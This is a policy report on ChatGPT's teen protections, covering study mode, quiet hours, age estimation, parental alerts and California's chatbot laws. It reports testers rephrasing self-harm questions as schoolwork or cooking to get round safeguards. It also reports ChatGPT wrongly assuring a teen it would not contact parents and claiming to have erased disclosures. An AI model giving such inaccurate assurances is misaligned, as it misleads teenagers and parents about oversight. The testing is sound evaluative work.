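The institute's testers used two accounts, one registered to a 13-year-old and the other to a 17-year-old. From each account, they sent 40 requests to complete either an eighth-grade problem set on the Pythagorean theorem or a high-school history assignment. During study hours set by a parent, a tester could return to ordinary ChatGPT without opening a settings menu, and ChatGPT then completed all the work.

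Teenagers can often get the answer without leaving study mode. A menu with the option "Show me the answer" appeared in 43% of replies on the younger account during study hours and in 90% of replies on the older account in study mode. When testers chose that option, ChatGPT generally gave the answer, though it occasionally declined to provide a finished assignment.

The homework reminders also failed to stop ChatGPT from doing assignments. With study mode off, ChatGPT suggested using it in 91% of the 80 tests but completed the assignment in all of them. Before ChatGPT for Teens launched, it had completed about 80% of the assignments. The reminders didn't necessarily cause the increase, because the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds of tests.

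OpenAI's *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua*, the Indonesian edition of its launch announcement, accurately describes study mode as "on by default" in new chats, but teens can turn it off. A father who schedules study hours from four to six could easily think he has arranged two hours of tutoring and stop looking at the homework. OpenAI could prevent this by adding "Your teen can leave study mode at any time" beside the setting. The father might then ask his son to explain how he solved a problem, which is a better check than any schedule.

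Quiet hours came much closer to locking the teenager out of the app. During the scheduled period, the app shut down, displayed a message that the parent had set quiet hours, and didn't let the teenager open a chat. However, the schedule depended on the clock on the teenager's device. The institute asked OpenAI to enforce the parent's schedule instead, which seems easy to do. Even then, quiet hours would apply only while the accounts stayed linked.

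The "Reduce sensitive content" setting mostly worked. With it on, ChatGPT refused explicit requests for romantic or sexual roleplay, but it sometimes played a romantic partner anyway. ChatGPT was less consistent about violence. In one test, it declined to roleplay someone threatening herself with a gun, then began narrating the scene in the next sentence.

Testers saw only two reminders to take a break in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. None appeared during three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread across different chats. ChatGPT seems to base the reminders on the length of each conversation, so a teenager who starts a new chat for every subject could use it all afternoon without seeing one.

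### When a teenager has an adult's account

All these protections depend on ChatGPT treating the user as a teenager. In September 2025, Biometric Update's *ChatGPT launches parental controls* described linked accounts as a step towards software OpenAI was planning, which would estimate users' ages and apply teenage settings automatically.

The institute tested that software on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers posing as young adolescents sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing rides from their parents. Some said outright that they were 13. None of the accounts switched to ChatGPT for Teens.

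ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13, but even then it applied no extra safeguards that the testers could see. The model can pick up an age from the conversation without any change to the account, so a reply that mentions a child's age doesn't show that the teenage protections are on. A parent would learn more by checking the age registered on the account.

A week may be too short for a fair test, because new accounts give OpenAI's software little history. A real 13-year-old might be reclassified after a few months. But the software also uses stated age, which the users in this test had provided.

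Making the software more sensitive would mistake more adults for teenagers and ask them to prove their age to an outside verification service. Some adults write "I'm 13" in a story or a joke. If a user repeatedly makes such statements, OpenAI could ask them to confirm their age before changing the account. It could also publish how often the software misses teenagers and misclassifies adults. The institute says OpenAI has published no safety data for individual features that would let outsiders check its claims.

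### How firm should a setting be?

OpenAI defends the "Show me the answer" option as giving teenagers agency over how they learn. This argument has some merit. A 17-year-old who will soon be at university or in a job needs practice deciding when to work through a problem and when to look up the answer. A student who has already tried the problem may also want the answer to check her own. And if ChatGPT would only tutor her, she could take the assignment to another assistant.

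The argument against a default that children can override is that it works only when the child already wants to follow it. Most teenagers with an assignment due in 15 minutes will choose the answer. Those with the least self-control will do so most often, and they are probably the ones the parent had in mind when setting the schedule.

British research on social media suggests that firm limits can be combined with education. The UK government's *Social media intervention research 2026* (2026) interviewed 13- to 17-year-olds who had taken part in trials of restrictions, and they described better sleep, mood and concentration. The benefits seemed more likely to last when the restrictions came with education and practical guidance, and when teenagers saw them as a shared norm rather than something imposed on them individually. These are teenagers' own impressions, but they support explaining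 a limit over making it easy to escape.

The settings should also depend on the teenager's age. The institute found no detectable difference in how ChatGPT treated accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. OpenAI could let parents choose whether study hours are a default or a lock, and suggest the lock for younger teenagers. The argument for a lock is stronger for quiet hours, whatever the teenager's age, because a tired teenager at one in the morning is badly placed to decide whether to keep chatting. If quiet hours are locked, the closing screen should include a crisis line for anyone who needs help during the night.

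### Do the controls shift responsibility to parents?

Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, said of Instagram's alerts about suicide and self-harm searches that Meta was "shifting the burden to parents" when it should be fixing its products (Ortutay, 2026, *As Meta battles addiction claims in court*). He argued that children deserve protection whether or not their parents enrol, and that companies shouldn't market a product to teenagers if it is unsafe without a parent's intervention.

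The companies answer that the main protections don't depend on parents. Instagram said it already blocked such material from teenagers' search results and directed them to helplines. A Meta spokesperson told TIME that hundreds of millions of teenagers in Teen Accounts were seeing less sensitive content and spending less time on Instagram at night. OpenAI likewise applies ChatGPT for Teens even when the teenager's account isn't linked to a parent's.

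This is a good answer about safeguards, provided the company knows the user's age and the safeguards work. It doesn't cover alerts, which a teenager without a linked parent can't trigger. Golin's standard is therefore a useful way to judge an assistant by testing the account of a child whose parents have done nothing. Linking should add something for families who want it, but it shouldn't be needed to make up for a safeguard that fails.

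*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reported that Meta agreed in August to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion and change its apps for teenagers. According to the California Attorney General's Office, the changes include default daily time limits and an overnight block that only a parent can lift, though the agreement needed a court's approval. A child whose parents never open the settings would have these limits on Meta's apps but no quiet hours on ChatGPT.

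Critics said the agreement still relied too much on parents. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, told Bansal and Hendrix that it should have addressed the designs that keep children on the apps. EPIC, a privacy organisation, called the commitments an improvement but said many overlapped with existing features that had fallen short. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data, but the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents may therefore still not learn how many families use supervision, even though Meta has promised to encourage more families to set it up.

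For ChatGPT, the institute suggests either requiring a linked parent or finding a way to notify or direct help to teenagers without one. A requirement would quickly increase the number of linked accounts. It would also shut out teenagers whose parents refuse or can't be trusted, and give others a reason to register as adults, which OpenAI's age estimation might not detect. Letting a teenager name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would reach some of these teenagers without that risk.

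## How much should parents be told?

Parents should be told quickly when their child may be in serious danger. Otherwise, most teenagers should be able to talk to an assistant in private, provided they know in advance what would lead to an alert. Many parents want to know much more, and for younger children they have a good case. But research on families suggests that parents usually learn more from what teenagers choose to tell them than from checking up on them, and that teenagers who feel spied on tell them less. Suicide is the main exception, because many young people who think about it never tell a parent.

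### What parents ask for

Driscoll and colleagues interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18, using 12 invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot. In one, a child asked how to start a small fire in their room without getting caught. In another, a child wrote "I love you." The parents read as many exchanges as they could in 45 minutes. When one worried them, they explained why and said how they would want to find out about it.

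Twenty of the 24 parents wanted alerts about concerning activity. Thirteen wanted to be able to read full transcripts afterwards, eight wanted summaries, and only one wanted to be there while the child used the chatbot. Parents could ask for more than one of these.

None of the exchanges involved suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, so these parents mostly asked for alerts about subjects that OpenAI's alerts don't cover. A safe reply from the chatbot didn't necessarily reassure them. The chatbot refused to help with the fire, but one parent still thought the child's intentions were something that "needs to be addressed right away". Twenty parents worried at some point about what a question might reveal about the child, whatever the chatbot had answered.

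The interviews probably exaggerate how many alerts parents would welcome. The researchers chose exchanges that had divided an earlier group of four parents, and a parent who has just read a dozen of them will be more watchful than one busy with everyday tasks. Of the 21 parents whose children had used a chatbot, only 11 had monitored or adjusted that use.

The information parents wanted depended more on their child than on the conversation with the chatbot. Parents of younger children were more likely to ask for transcripts, while parents of older ones preferred alerts. One parent expected to monitor a younger son differently because he had a different personality and would want different things from a chatbot. Most parents asked for the same kinds of information whether the child in the example was hacking an account or asking about a stove.

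### Where parents and experts disagree

*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared, in its main study, eight parents with 13 people who had studied or worked in developmental psychology. Participants read excerpts from young people's real conversations with Character.AI characters and discussed what worried them and what the service should do about it.

Parents tended to react to a single event, such as one mention of self-harm or one flirtatious message. Experts wanted to know whether it happened again, became more intense or took up more of the teenager's time.

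| What comes up in the conversation | What parents tended to want | What experts tended to want |
|---|---|---|
| A suicidal message | An alert at once | An alert, though one would start with a hotline if the mention was fleeting |
| Self-harm | An alert at the first mention | An alert if the teenager keeps returning to it |
| Sadness or loneliness | Often an alert | No alert |
| Bullying | An alert | Encouragement to tell a parent or another adult |
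| Sex, drugs or disturbing roleplay | An alert | Support and resources for the teenager |

The two groups were closest on suicide, so most of their disagreement concerns alerts that ChatGPT doesn't send.

The experts thought that teenagers wouldn't be open with a chatbot, or wouldn't use it at all, if their parents could see everything. They added that some parents would overreact or wouldn't know how to help. The parents felt directly responsible for their children's safety and wanted the chance to step in early. One asked for an alert "even if it's the most minor conversation". Parents also know things that an expert couldn't learn from an excerpt, for example that their child's depression last year began with the same kind of remark.

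Having children doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the researchers counted anyone who was both a parent and an expert as an expert. One expert who objected to logging conversations for parents had a 16-year-old son. But the expert group was small, and its members didn't necessarily treat suicidal teenagers professionally, since a relevant degree was enough to qualify.

Waiting for a pattern, as the experts favor, requires the company to store what a teenager says and monitor her more closely, even though the aim is to tell her parents less. Waiting can also miss a teenager who makes only one clear statement. Yu and colleagues suggest that detection systems combine both approaches. An explicit wish to die or a plan could trigger an alert immediately, while vaguer signs could trigger one only if repeated.

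The groups disagreed much less about what an alert should contain. Both wanted some context and advice on how to start a conversation, and neither favoured sending the raw transcript. Some parents wanted a short account of what the chat was about and what the system had found inappropriate. Other suggestions included a risk level and the number of times the problem had come up. ChatGPT's alerts include the advice but not the context.

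The 13 parents who asked Driscoll and colleagues for transcripts don't really contradict this. They wanted to be able to look up a conversation later, which is different from receiving it on their phone with the alert.

### What parents notice and what they miss

More information wouldn't necessarily show parents what matters most to their child. Berkane and colleagues analysed Reddit posts by parents and teenagers. Parents raised sexual or otherwise unsuitable content as a risk in 47% of their posts, and teenagers in 6%. Parents mentioned attachment and dependence almost as often as teenagers did (16% against 19%), but they described comfort or company as a benefit in only 5% of their posts, compared with 27% for teenagers.

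The sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The 5% is seven of the 139 parents' posts, and some parents were writing about much younger children. An AI model also did most of the sorting, and it agreed only moderately with human coders about which posts described emotional support as a benefit.

Still, the pattern fits the researchers' explanation that parents notice late hours and explicit messages more easily than ordinary-looking conversations. A father could read all of his daughter's chats and not realise she had told no one else that she was lonely. If she knew he was reading them, she might also delete some, as one mother on the forums knew her own daughter was doing.

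Berkane and colleagues argue that instead of monitoring their children more, parents should talk with them about how they use these systems. The teenagers' posts support this, because in them the teenagers raised problems the parents hadn't noticed, including the body ideals that chatbots described and the lack of confidentiality when using one as a therapist. Parents who are thinking of taking a chatbot away have a particular reason to ask first, because if it is the only place where the child talks about her problems, she will need another.

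### How parents find things out

For a long time, researchers measured how closely parents monitored teenagers by asking how much the parents knew about the teenagers' whereabouts, friends and activities. According to *a historical overview of the field*, this assumed that parents who monitored would know these things and that other parents would not, but both assumptions turned out to be doubtful.

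Parents can also find out because the child tells them. *Social Media Use and Monitoring for Adolescents With Depression* distinguishes this disclosure from parents asking questions or setting rules, and describes it as the best predictor of what parents know. Research on a large group of Swedish teenagers, summarised in *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing*, reached the same conclusion and also found that parents often overestimate how much they know.

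Teenagers who tell their parents more tend to have fewer problems, but this doesn't prove that telling protects them. Teenagers who are doing well have less to hide, and they probably already get on better with their parents.

Asking questions seems to help in some families. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* followed changes within the same families and found that when parents asked more, teenagers told them more, and the other way round. In the Swedish research, however, asking did not protect teenagers the way their own disclosure did, and it could make matters worse for those with a poor relationship with their parents.

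How much adolescents tell their parents may depend more on how the parents behave than on whether they ask. *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control* (Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,215 adolescents in eight countries from age 13 to 16. Adolescents whose parents tried to control them by making them feel guilty or withdrawing affection were more likely to feel overcontrolled, and those who felt that way told their parents less. Parents' questions predicted that adolescents would volunteer more, but this link disappeared when the measure also included keeping secrets.

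The most direct evidence about intrusion comes from *I still haven't found what I'm looking for* (2013), a three-year study of 497 Dutch adolescents and their parents. When adolescents felt that their parents were invading their privacy, both parents knew less about their lives a year later. For mothers, the adolescents' increased secrecy helped explain the drop. The study measured how invaded the adolescents felt, not what their parents did, so two children with the same controls on their accounts could react differently.

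How a parent responds to an AI alert matters a great deal. A father who tells his son "I got a message and I'm worried about you" is inviting him to talk. If he demands the phone and reads it instead, his son will probably tell him less next time, and may tell the chatbot less too.

### Do teenagers object to being monitored?

Many adolescents accept parental monitoring of at least some kinds of information. Boele, Bülow and Keijsers (2026), in *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances*, surveyed 525 pairs of Dutch parents and adolescents. Nearly every parent used an app or website to check their child's school performance, location or finances. Most adolescents accepted this, though they were less comfortable with location tracking. Parents who checked more often tended to be more overprotective, but their children did not report more symptoms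 of anxiety or depression.

That is good evidence against the idea that all monitoring makes teenagers unhappy, though a single survey can't show what tracking does over time. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because a maths grade or a location reveals much less than a conversation about why someone dreads going to school. Teenagers were already less willing to share their location than their grades.

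Teenagers seem to like dedicated monitoring apps much less. Yu and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which 76% of children's reviews of parental control apps gave one star. Annoyed users are more likely to write reviews, and many of these apps show parents far more than ChatGPT does, so the figure is weak evidence of how teenagers would feel about an occasional alert.

Neither Driscoll and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues interviewed children about alerts. Driscoll and colleagues recommend future research on how alerts affect a child's willingness to share concerns, the most important question here. Researchers could interview teenagers with linked accounts and ask what they have stopped telling the assistant since learning about the alerts.

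### What parents do after an alert about suicide

The case for alerts is strongest where children are least likely to tell their parents themselves. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that between 35% and 43% of young people with a history of suicidal thoughts or self-harm have never told their parents about it. They are more likely to tell a friend.

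Burke and colleagues surveyed 217 American parents who had recently received a suicide-risk alert from MMGuardian, a paid app that scans a child's text messages, web browsing and social media. For 32% of them, the alert was the first sign that their child might be at risk. About 70% looked at it within five minutes.

Most parents then responded as a clinician would hope. The most common responses included telling the child they loved them and talking with them to learn more. About three-quarters asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Some parents avoid this question because of what the researchers describe as a mistaken belief that it will plant the idea. Around a third locked away or searched for things the child could use to hurt themselves, which is one of the more effective ways to prevent a suicide.

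Nearly a third also restricted the child's phone or other device, and just under a tenth reduced the child's time with friends. These restrictions are sometimes necessary, but a teenager may experience them as punishment for having suicidal thoughts, and they can cut her off from the friends she is most likely to confide in. Advice that arrives with an alert should therefore specifically address whether to restrict the phone, since a worried parent is likely to think of that first.

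62% of the parents thought the alert had improved their relationship with their child, and 35% saw no effect. But about a quarter thought it had damaged their child's trust in them. Both can happen in the same family, since a mother may feel closer to her son after a long talk about how unhappy he has been, while he worries about what else she has been reading.

The researchers surveyed only parents, most of them within two days of the alert, and the children might have given a less favourable account. Parents who volunteer for a study like this are probably more interested in mental health than most parents. The researchers also excluded parents who weren't concerned after reading the alert, many of whom had presumably received a false alarm. The results therefore show how parents respond to alerts they take seriously, not to the average alert. The parents had received an average of about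 15 such alerts each since subscribing.

Despite those limits, the study is a good reason to send alerts about suicide. A third of these parents hadn't known, and most of them responded kindly. The study doesn't similarly support alerts about flirting or sadness, where the danger is smaller and the loss of trust might be just as great.

### When an alert could put a child in danger

Some children have good reason to fear the parent who would receive the alert. A girl may be suicidal because her father hits her. If OpenAI alerts him, he learns that she has been talking to ChatGPT and may guess what about, which could be worse for her than no alert.

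Sexuality and gender raise a related problem, even in homes where nobody is violent. Suppose a boy tells ChatGPT that he is gay, that his parents would throw him out if they knew, and that he doesn't want to be alive. The alert would mention only self-harm, which partly protects him. But his parents will ask what is wrong, and he will have to invent an answer or tell them before he is ready.

Cases like this may not be rare among the children alerts are about. In the study by Burke and colleagues, parents described 13% of the children as transgender or gender diverse, and only about half as heterosexual. Because these figures reflect what parents knew or thought they knew, they can't show how many of the other children were keeping something similar from their parents.

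The same chatbot answer can also look supportive to one adult and harmful to another. Yu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot affirming a teenager's same-sex attraction, which experts may consider helpful but some conservative parents would object to. Some parents might like an alert whenever a conversation conflicts with their family's values, but in this case the alert would reveal their child's sexuality, which no alert or summary should do. Meta's topic list avoids this partly by accident, because "self-identity" appears under "Relationships" whatever the child asked about relationships.

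An alert can still endanger a teenager with a violent parent even if it leaves out details. A company could do more by letting its reviewers contact another adult whom the teenager has named in advance. The parent on the linked account should not be able to see or veto the choice, because that would make it hardest for teenagers with violent parents to name someone.

A teenager could stop an alert by falsely claiming that her parents are dangerous. So when a teenager makes this claim, the company should alert someone else instead of her parents. If she hasn't named anyone else to contact, the company could connect her with a crisis service whose staff can talk to her and decide what to do. It would call emergency services only as a last resort, when her life is at immediate risk, because police who come to the house may also tell a violent father what she has said.

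Reviewers will not always know that a home is unsafe. A reviewer who reads only the messages about suicide may miss a teenager's remark about her father from the week before. A simple remedy would be for the assistant to ask a teenager who discloses a crisis whether she would feel safe if a parent found out. Her answer would help the reviewer, and being asked would show her that she has some say in what happens.

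### A counsellor's rule of confidentiality

School counsellors and therapists deal with the same conflict. A counsellor usually explains at the first meeting that what a teenager says will stay between them, with a few exceptions, such as when the teenager is in serious danger or someone is hurting her. One expert whom Yu and colleagues interviewed thought that a chatbot shouldn't treat suicide "any different than an actual counseling session". The researchers note that teenagers disclose more when they aren't under constant surveillance.

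ChatGPT's alerts already resemble this rule in one respect, because parents learn about a few serious dangers and can't read the rest. The resemblance is weaker for the teenager, because a counsellor explains the exceptions before the teenager confides in her, whereas ChatGPT told one tester that it wouldn't contact parents even though alerts were on.

A good counsellor also tells the teenager before calling home. They might agree on what to say or make the call together, and the teenager can explain why she is afraid of one parent but not the other. With ChatGPT, a teenager may first learn about an alert when her mother knocks on the door. If the company warned her in advance, she could speak to her mother first, which would be closer to telling her voluntarily. When there is no immediate danger, the company could wait an hour before sending the alert to give her time to do so.

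Waiting an hour would be a mistake if she might act on her thoughts in that time. Some teenagers would also respond to the warning by closing the app or deleting the conversation. A counsellor can keep talking to a frightened teenager and see how she reacts, but an assistant can't do this nearly as well. So if the danger looks immediate, the company should warn the teenager and alert the parent at the same time, and delay the alert only in less urgent cases.

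Stating the exceptions also has a drawback. Teenagers already keep secrets when they expect bad consequences, so a teenager who knows that certain statements trigger an alert may avoid making them. The assistant then wouldn't detect a crisis, and her parents wouldn't be alerted. A company that didn't disclose this might therefore detect more crises at first, but the advantage wouldn't last, because teenagers would soon tell one another about the unexpected alerts.

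The rule would also need to be clear to a 13-year-old. When the accounts are linked, the assistant could explain that her parents can't read her chats, that the company may contact them if she seems to be in serious danger, and that it would tell them the type of concern but not what she wrote. It should repeat this from time to time, because she may not remember the details six months later.

Confidentiality can change after a crisis. Driscoll and colleagues propose that an alert could lead first to a short conversation between parent and child. If the parent needs to see more for a while, the child should know about it, and the extra access should end when the problem has passed. For example, after an alert about self-harm, a mother and her 15-year-old son might agree that she can see the topics of his chats for a month. Without an end date, her access could easily last until he was 18.

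### What should change with age

A 17-year-old should have more privacy than a nine-year-old. Privacy law already takes a child's age or understanding into account, as *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (Addae, Rogachova and colleagues, 2026) explains. In the United States, parents can review and delete the personal information that online services collect from children under 13. In the European Union, a parent has to authorise the use of a child's data until the child is 16, though some countries set the age as low as 13. Canada's federal privacy law sets no fixed age, and its rules depend on how well the child understands what is happening.

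These laws support treating 13 as a reasonable age to give children more privacy, but they concern data and don't settle whether parents should read their children's chats.

Before then, parents can reasonably see full conversations, as long as the child knows. Young children often need help understanding an answer, and they are less likely to be using the assistant to work out something they can't discuss at home. Using the assistant together some of the time would be better still. Even for this age group, a service should be able to withhold a conversation in which a child describes abuse by a parent.

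For teenagers aged 13 to about 15, alerts about serious danger are a better default than transcripts. A short list of topics that the parent and teenager can both see may also be reasonable, if the topics are too broad to reveal anything about sexuality or health. Teenagers tend to tell their parents less during these years, according to Selçuk and colleagues, so parents will often feel that they are losing touch just as their children start to need more privacy. Reading the chats might relieve that feeling, but the Dutch research on privacy suggests that it could also speed up the decline in what teenagers tell their parents.

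Alerts about 16- and 17-year-olds should be limited to crises, and the teenagers should have more influence over who receives them. ChatGPT currently makes this change all at once, at 18. OpenAI could let 16-year-olds name a trusted contact alongside the linked parent, then keep that contact when the parent's alerts end at 18.

Age is only a rough guide to what a child needs, and the parents who spoke to Driscoll and colleagues were right to consider personality as well. A 17-year-old who left hospital last month after a suicide attempt may need closer attention than a cheerful 13-year-old. But the 17-year-old should still know what her parents can see, and should help decide how long they can see it.

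## Should companies publish what triggers an alert, and does any law require it?

Companies should publish what triggers an alert, how long the alert should take to arrive, and which worrying conversations will never trigger one. Neither California nor Canada requires that much. From July 2027, a new California law will require companies to publish a description of their crisis procedures, but only a general one. If a child is in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, the law lets a company either tell a linked parent or give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line.

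### What an entry should contain

Parents learn very little from the name of a concern alone. "Disordered eating" could refer to a girl who has stopped eating lunch, or to an overcautious interpretation of a boy's question about protein. A usable entry would define the concern and give examples of what does and doesn't trigger an alert. It would also explain whether one message is enough, who checks the case, when the alert should arrive and what it will contain. Parents also need to know which parts of the product the alert covers and which related conversations it excludes.

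The table illustrates a complete entry for disordered eating, in wording that no company uses. The last two columns show whether OpenAI and Meta publish the same kind of information today. Meta has announced no alerts about eating, so its column refers to its alerts about suicide and self-harm.

| Part of the entry | Illustration: disordered eating | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | The teenager describes restricting food, purging or exercising in a way that may be harming their health, or asks for help to do so | Partly: one phrase | Partly: a general description |
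| An example that counts | "I threw up after dinner again and nearly fainted" | No | No |
| A similar example that doesn't | "I feel fat today, so no dessert for me", said once | No | No |
| One message or a pattern | One message if it mentions purging, fainting or another sign of physical danger; otherwise, signs on several days. "I was joking" doesn't cancel the review | No | No |
| Who reviews it | A trained employee, who reads the surrounding conversation before any alert goes out | Yes | Yes |
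| Expected delay | Within an hour of the message, once alerts are active; they start up to three hours after linking | Partly: only the wait after linking is on the help page | No |
| What the message says | The type of concern, the time of the conversation and advice on how to talk about it; no quotations | Yes, though its alerts omit the time | Partly |
| Where it applies | Ordinary chats; not the coding tool or the agent for longer tasks | Yes | Partly |
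| What never triggers it | Recipes, sports nutrition, fiction, schoolwork about eating disorders and worries about a friend, unless the teenager also describes their own behaviour | Not for this concern | No |

The condition in the last row is important because teenagers can disguise a question. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, one invented teenager asked ChatGPT directly about injuring herself. When it redirected her, she asked again as if for a school project, and then as if she were cooking. A rule that exempted all schoolwork would have helped her avoid an alert.

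OpenAI already publishes what its violence alerts exclude, so it could do the same for disordered eating. The most serious omission is that OpenAI doesn't say whether one message is enough to trigger an alert. The institute suspects that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations, and OpenAI neither confirms nor rules this out on its help page. If OpenAI does wait for a pattern, parents should know that a first disclosure may not reach them.

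### What publishing would change

Ersoz and colleagues, who proposed a published list after auditing ChatGPT, warned that families who rely on the email alerts may feel safer than they are. Suppose a mother is worried that someone is blackmailing her son with a photograph. If the list made clear that ChatGPT doesn't send alerts about blackmail, she would know to ask him herself. A list that named only the covered concerns would help her less, because she might assume blackmail came under one of them.

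Even with a complete list of what triggers an alert, a parent wouldn't know how often those alerts fail. Companies should therefore publish error rates with the list. Otherwise, a detailed list could make parents more confident in a system that still misses many crises.

A published list of alert triggers would let teenagers know the limits of their privacy before they confide anything. ChatGPT would also be less likely to falsely assure them that it won't contact their parents if OpenAI gave it the list.

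Teenagers also need to know what happens to an alert if they take back what they said. In another of the institute's tests, someone posing as a 13-year-old described going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT answered that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also recommended speaking to an adult. A teenager who got that answer after mentioning suicide might well think she had cancelled any alert. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain whether taking back a statement cancels an alert.

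The benefit to outside testers is the easiest to show. One of the institute's characters, a 17-year-old who had been in residential treatment for an eating disorder, proposed a strict diet before a competition and reported fainting and palpitations after practice, but no alert arrived. Under the illustrative entry, her account of fainting should have been enough to trigger an alert, so the missing alert would count as a failure if alerts were active on her account. Under OpenAI's current wording, it might also mean that the company was waiting for a pattern.

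Ersoz and colleagues had the same difficulty interpreting missing alerts. A published list of triggers would show which subjects a company leaves out on purpose. If the company also published the delay, testers would know how long to wait before recording a failure. OpenAI and the institute might not have argued about newly linked accounts if, before the tests began, the help page had mentioned the three-hour wait.

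### What could stay private

Publishing what triggers an alert could teach teenagers what to avoid saying. They will learn some of this from friends anyway, but a list with exact phrases and counts would make evasion easier for those who are only half inclined to hide something. These may be the teenagers an alert could help most.

Companies can reduce this risk by publishing the categories, typical examples and delays while keeping the detection details private. The illustrative entry therefore uses "on several days" where the company's internal rule might have a number, and it leaves out word lists and classifier scores. Ersoz and colleagues similarly report results by category but withhold the wording that reliably got past ChatGPT's safeguards.

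Parents then have to trust the company about what it keeps private, unless an independent auditor can inspect it. The auditor could check that "several days" doesn't mean thirty days and that the reviewers have the training the company describes.

Companies also have a self-interested reason to be vague. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) warns businesses that published safety plans could become a roadmap for class actions if the measures they describe prove inadequate. A published list of alert triggers would carry the same risk. If OpenAI promised an alert within an hour and a family waited three days, the family's lawyer would quote the promise. Companies that publish a list voluntarily are therefore likely to hedge it with words like "may". The best remedy is a law that specifies what the list must contain, including how long alerts take, so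 that a company can't lower its legal risk by leaving that out.

Definitions will also change, as OpenAI's did several times in 2026. This is a reason for companies to date each entry, keep old versions available and send parents with linked accounts a short notice when a concern is added or removed.

A stronger objection is that nobody reads long lists. To understand how OpenAI protects teenagers' data, privacy reviewers working with the institute had to go through more than 31 official documents, as well as blog posts and marketing material, which few parents would do. Companies could instead show a parent and teenager one sentence for each concern when their accounts are linked, with the full entry a click away. Most parents would read only those sentences, but journalists, schools and testers would read the rest and could warn families about the gaps.

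### Three duties that laws can impose

A law can require a company to alert parents, give them controls or publish information. These are separate duties, because a company could publish a thorough account of its crisis procedures without alerting any parents.

| Law or bill | Alert parents | Offer parental controls | Publish information |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, already law | No | No | The company's suicide and self-harm protocol; a state office will post data from yearly reports, which start in July 2027 |
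| California's SB 1119, "Adam's Law", with main duties from 1 July 2027 | One of two options if self-harm is imminent; required, if practicable, after known serious self-harm or death | Yes | A high-level child safety policy and summaries of audits |
| Canada's Bill C-34, not yet passed | Not in the government's summary | Not in the government's summary, though regulations could add them | Digital safety plans, including statistics |

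The table leaves out bills in the US Congress and the rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia, some of which may go further.

### California's first law counts referrals

SB 243, passed in 2025, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots, among others. It could cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT, although a company might dispute that.

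If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or mentions self-harm, the company must refer them to a crisis service, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). The company must also publish details of its protocol on its website. From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year how many of these referrals they made. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that the reports must contain no personal information. California's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the data.

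The count will be hard to interpret, like the hotline total OpenAI cited against the institute. A rise could mean that a company got better at detecting crises, gained users or started giving hotline numbers to people who didn't need them. The count also doesn't show how many crises the company missed.

The count doesn't include alerts to parents. California could make the reports much more useful to families by also asking how many parents received an alert, how long each alert took, and how many minors had linked accounts.

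### Adam's Law makes the alert optional

California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes two earlier, failed attempts to regulate children's chatbots. The governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then proposed a ballot measure together, but halted it after other child-safety groups objected to its contents and to how the two had proposed it.

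The law's supporters have described it as requiring alerts. California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the bill's three authors, lists "provisions requiring notice to a parent" when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. The enacted text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is weaker. If a company determines that a child is at credible and imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

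- If the accounts are linked, it can notify the parent as soon as practicable, unless doing so risks serious harm to the child. It must also tell the child that it is notifying the parent.
- It can give the child a direct way to reach the 988 crisis line or an equivalent service.

A company that adds a button for calling 988 can therefore comply without alerting a parent. This choice makes sense when the parent is dangerous or no parent account is linked. It is harder to defend when a linked parent could safely help, because a child in crisis may not press the button.

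As of June, a much stricter draft of the law would have required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if the child's account showed a substantial risk of certain harms, including severe psychological harm and foreseeable financial harm caused by using the chatbot. Parents would have received many more alerts, some about matters a teenager could reasonably keep private. Twelve hours would have been far too long for a suicidal child, but it was a clear deadline. The final law requires notice only "as soon as practicable", which parents and testers will find difficult to measure.

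The duty is firmer once a child has been hurt. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on" their conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent as soon as practicable, if it hasn't already. This could apply even without a linked account, though a company that doesn't know who the parents are could presumably say that notifying them wasn't practicable. It is unclear whether "based on" means that the conversations must have contributed to the harm or only revealed it.

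This part of the law doesn't include the exception for a dangerous parent. If a girl tells a chatbot that she cut herself badly last night after her father hit her, the company might have to notify her father. A company could argue that an unsafe notice isn't "practicable", but the law should have repeated the exception.

Whichever option a company chooses for emergencies, it must clearly explain to children with linked accounts, in terms suited to their age, that a parent may be notified about potential risks to their safety or well-being. If ChatGPT kept assuring teenagers with linked accounts that it wouldn't contact their parents, OpenAI would have trouble reconciling that with the law.

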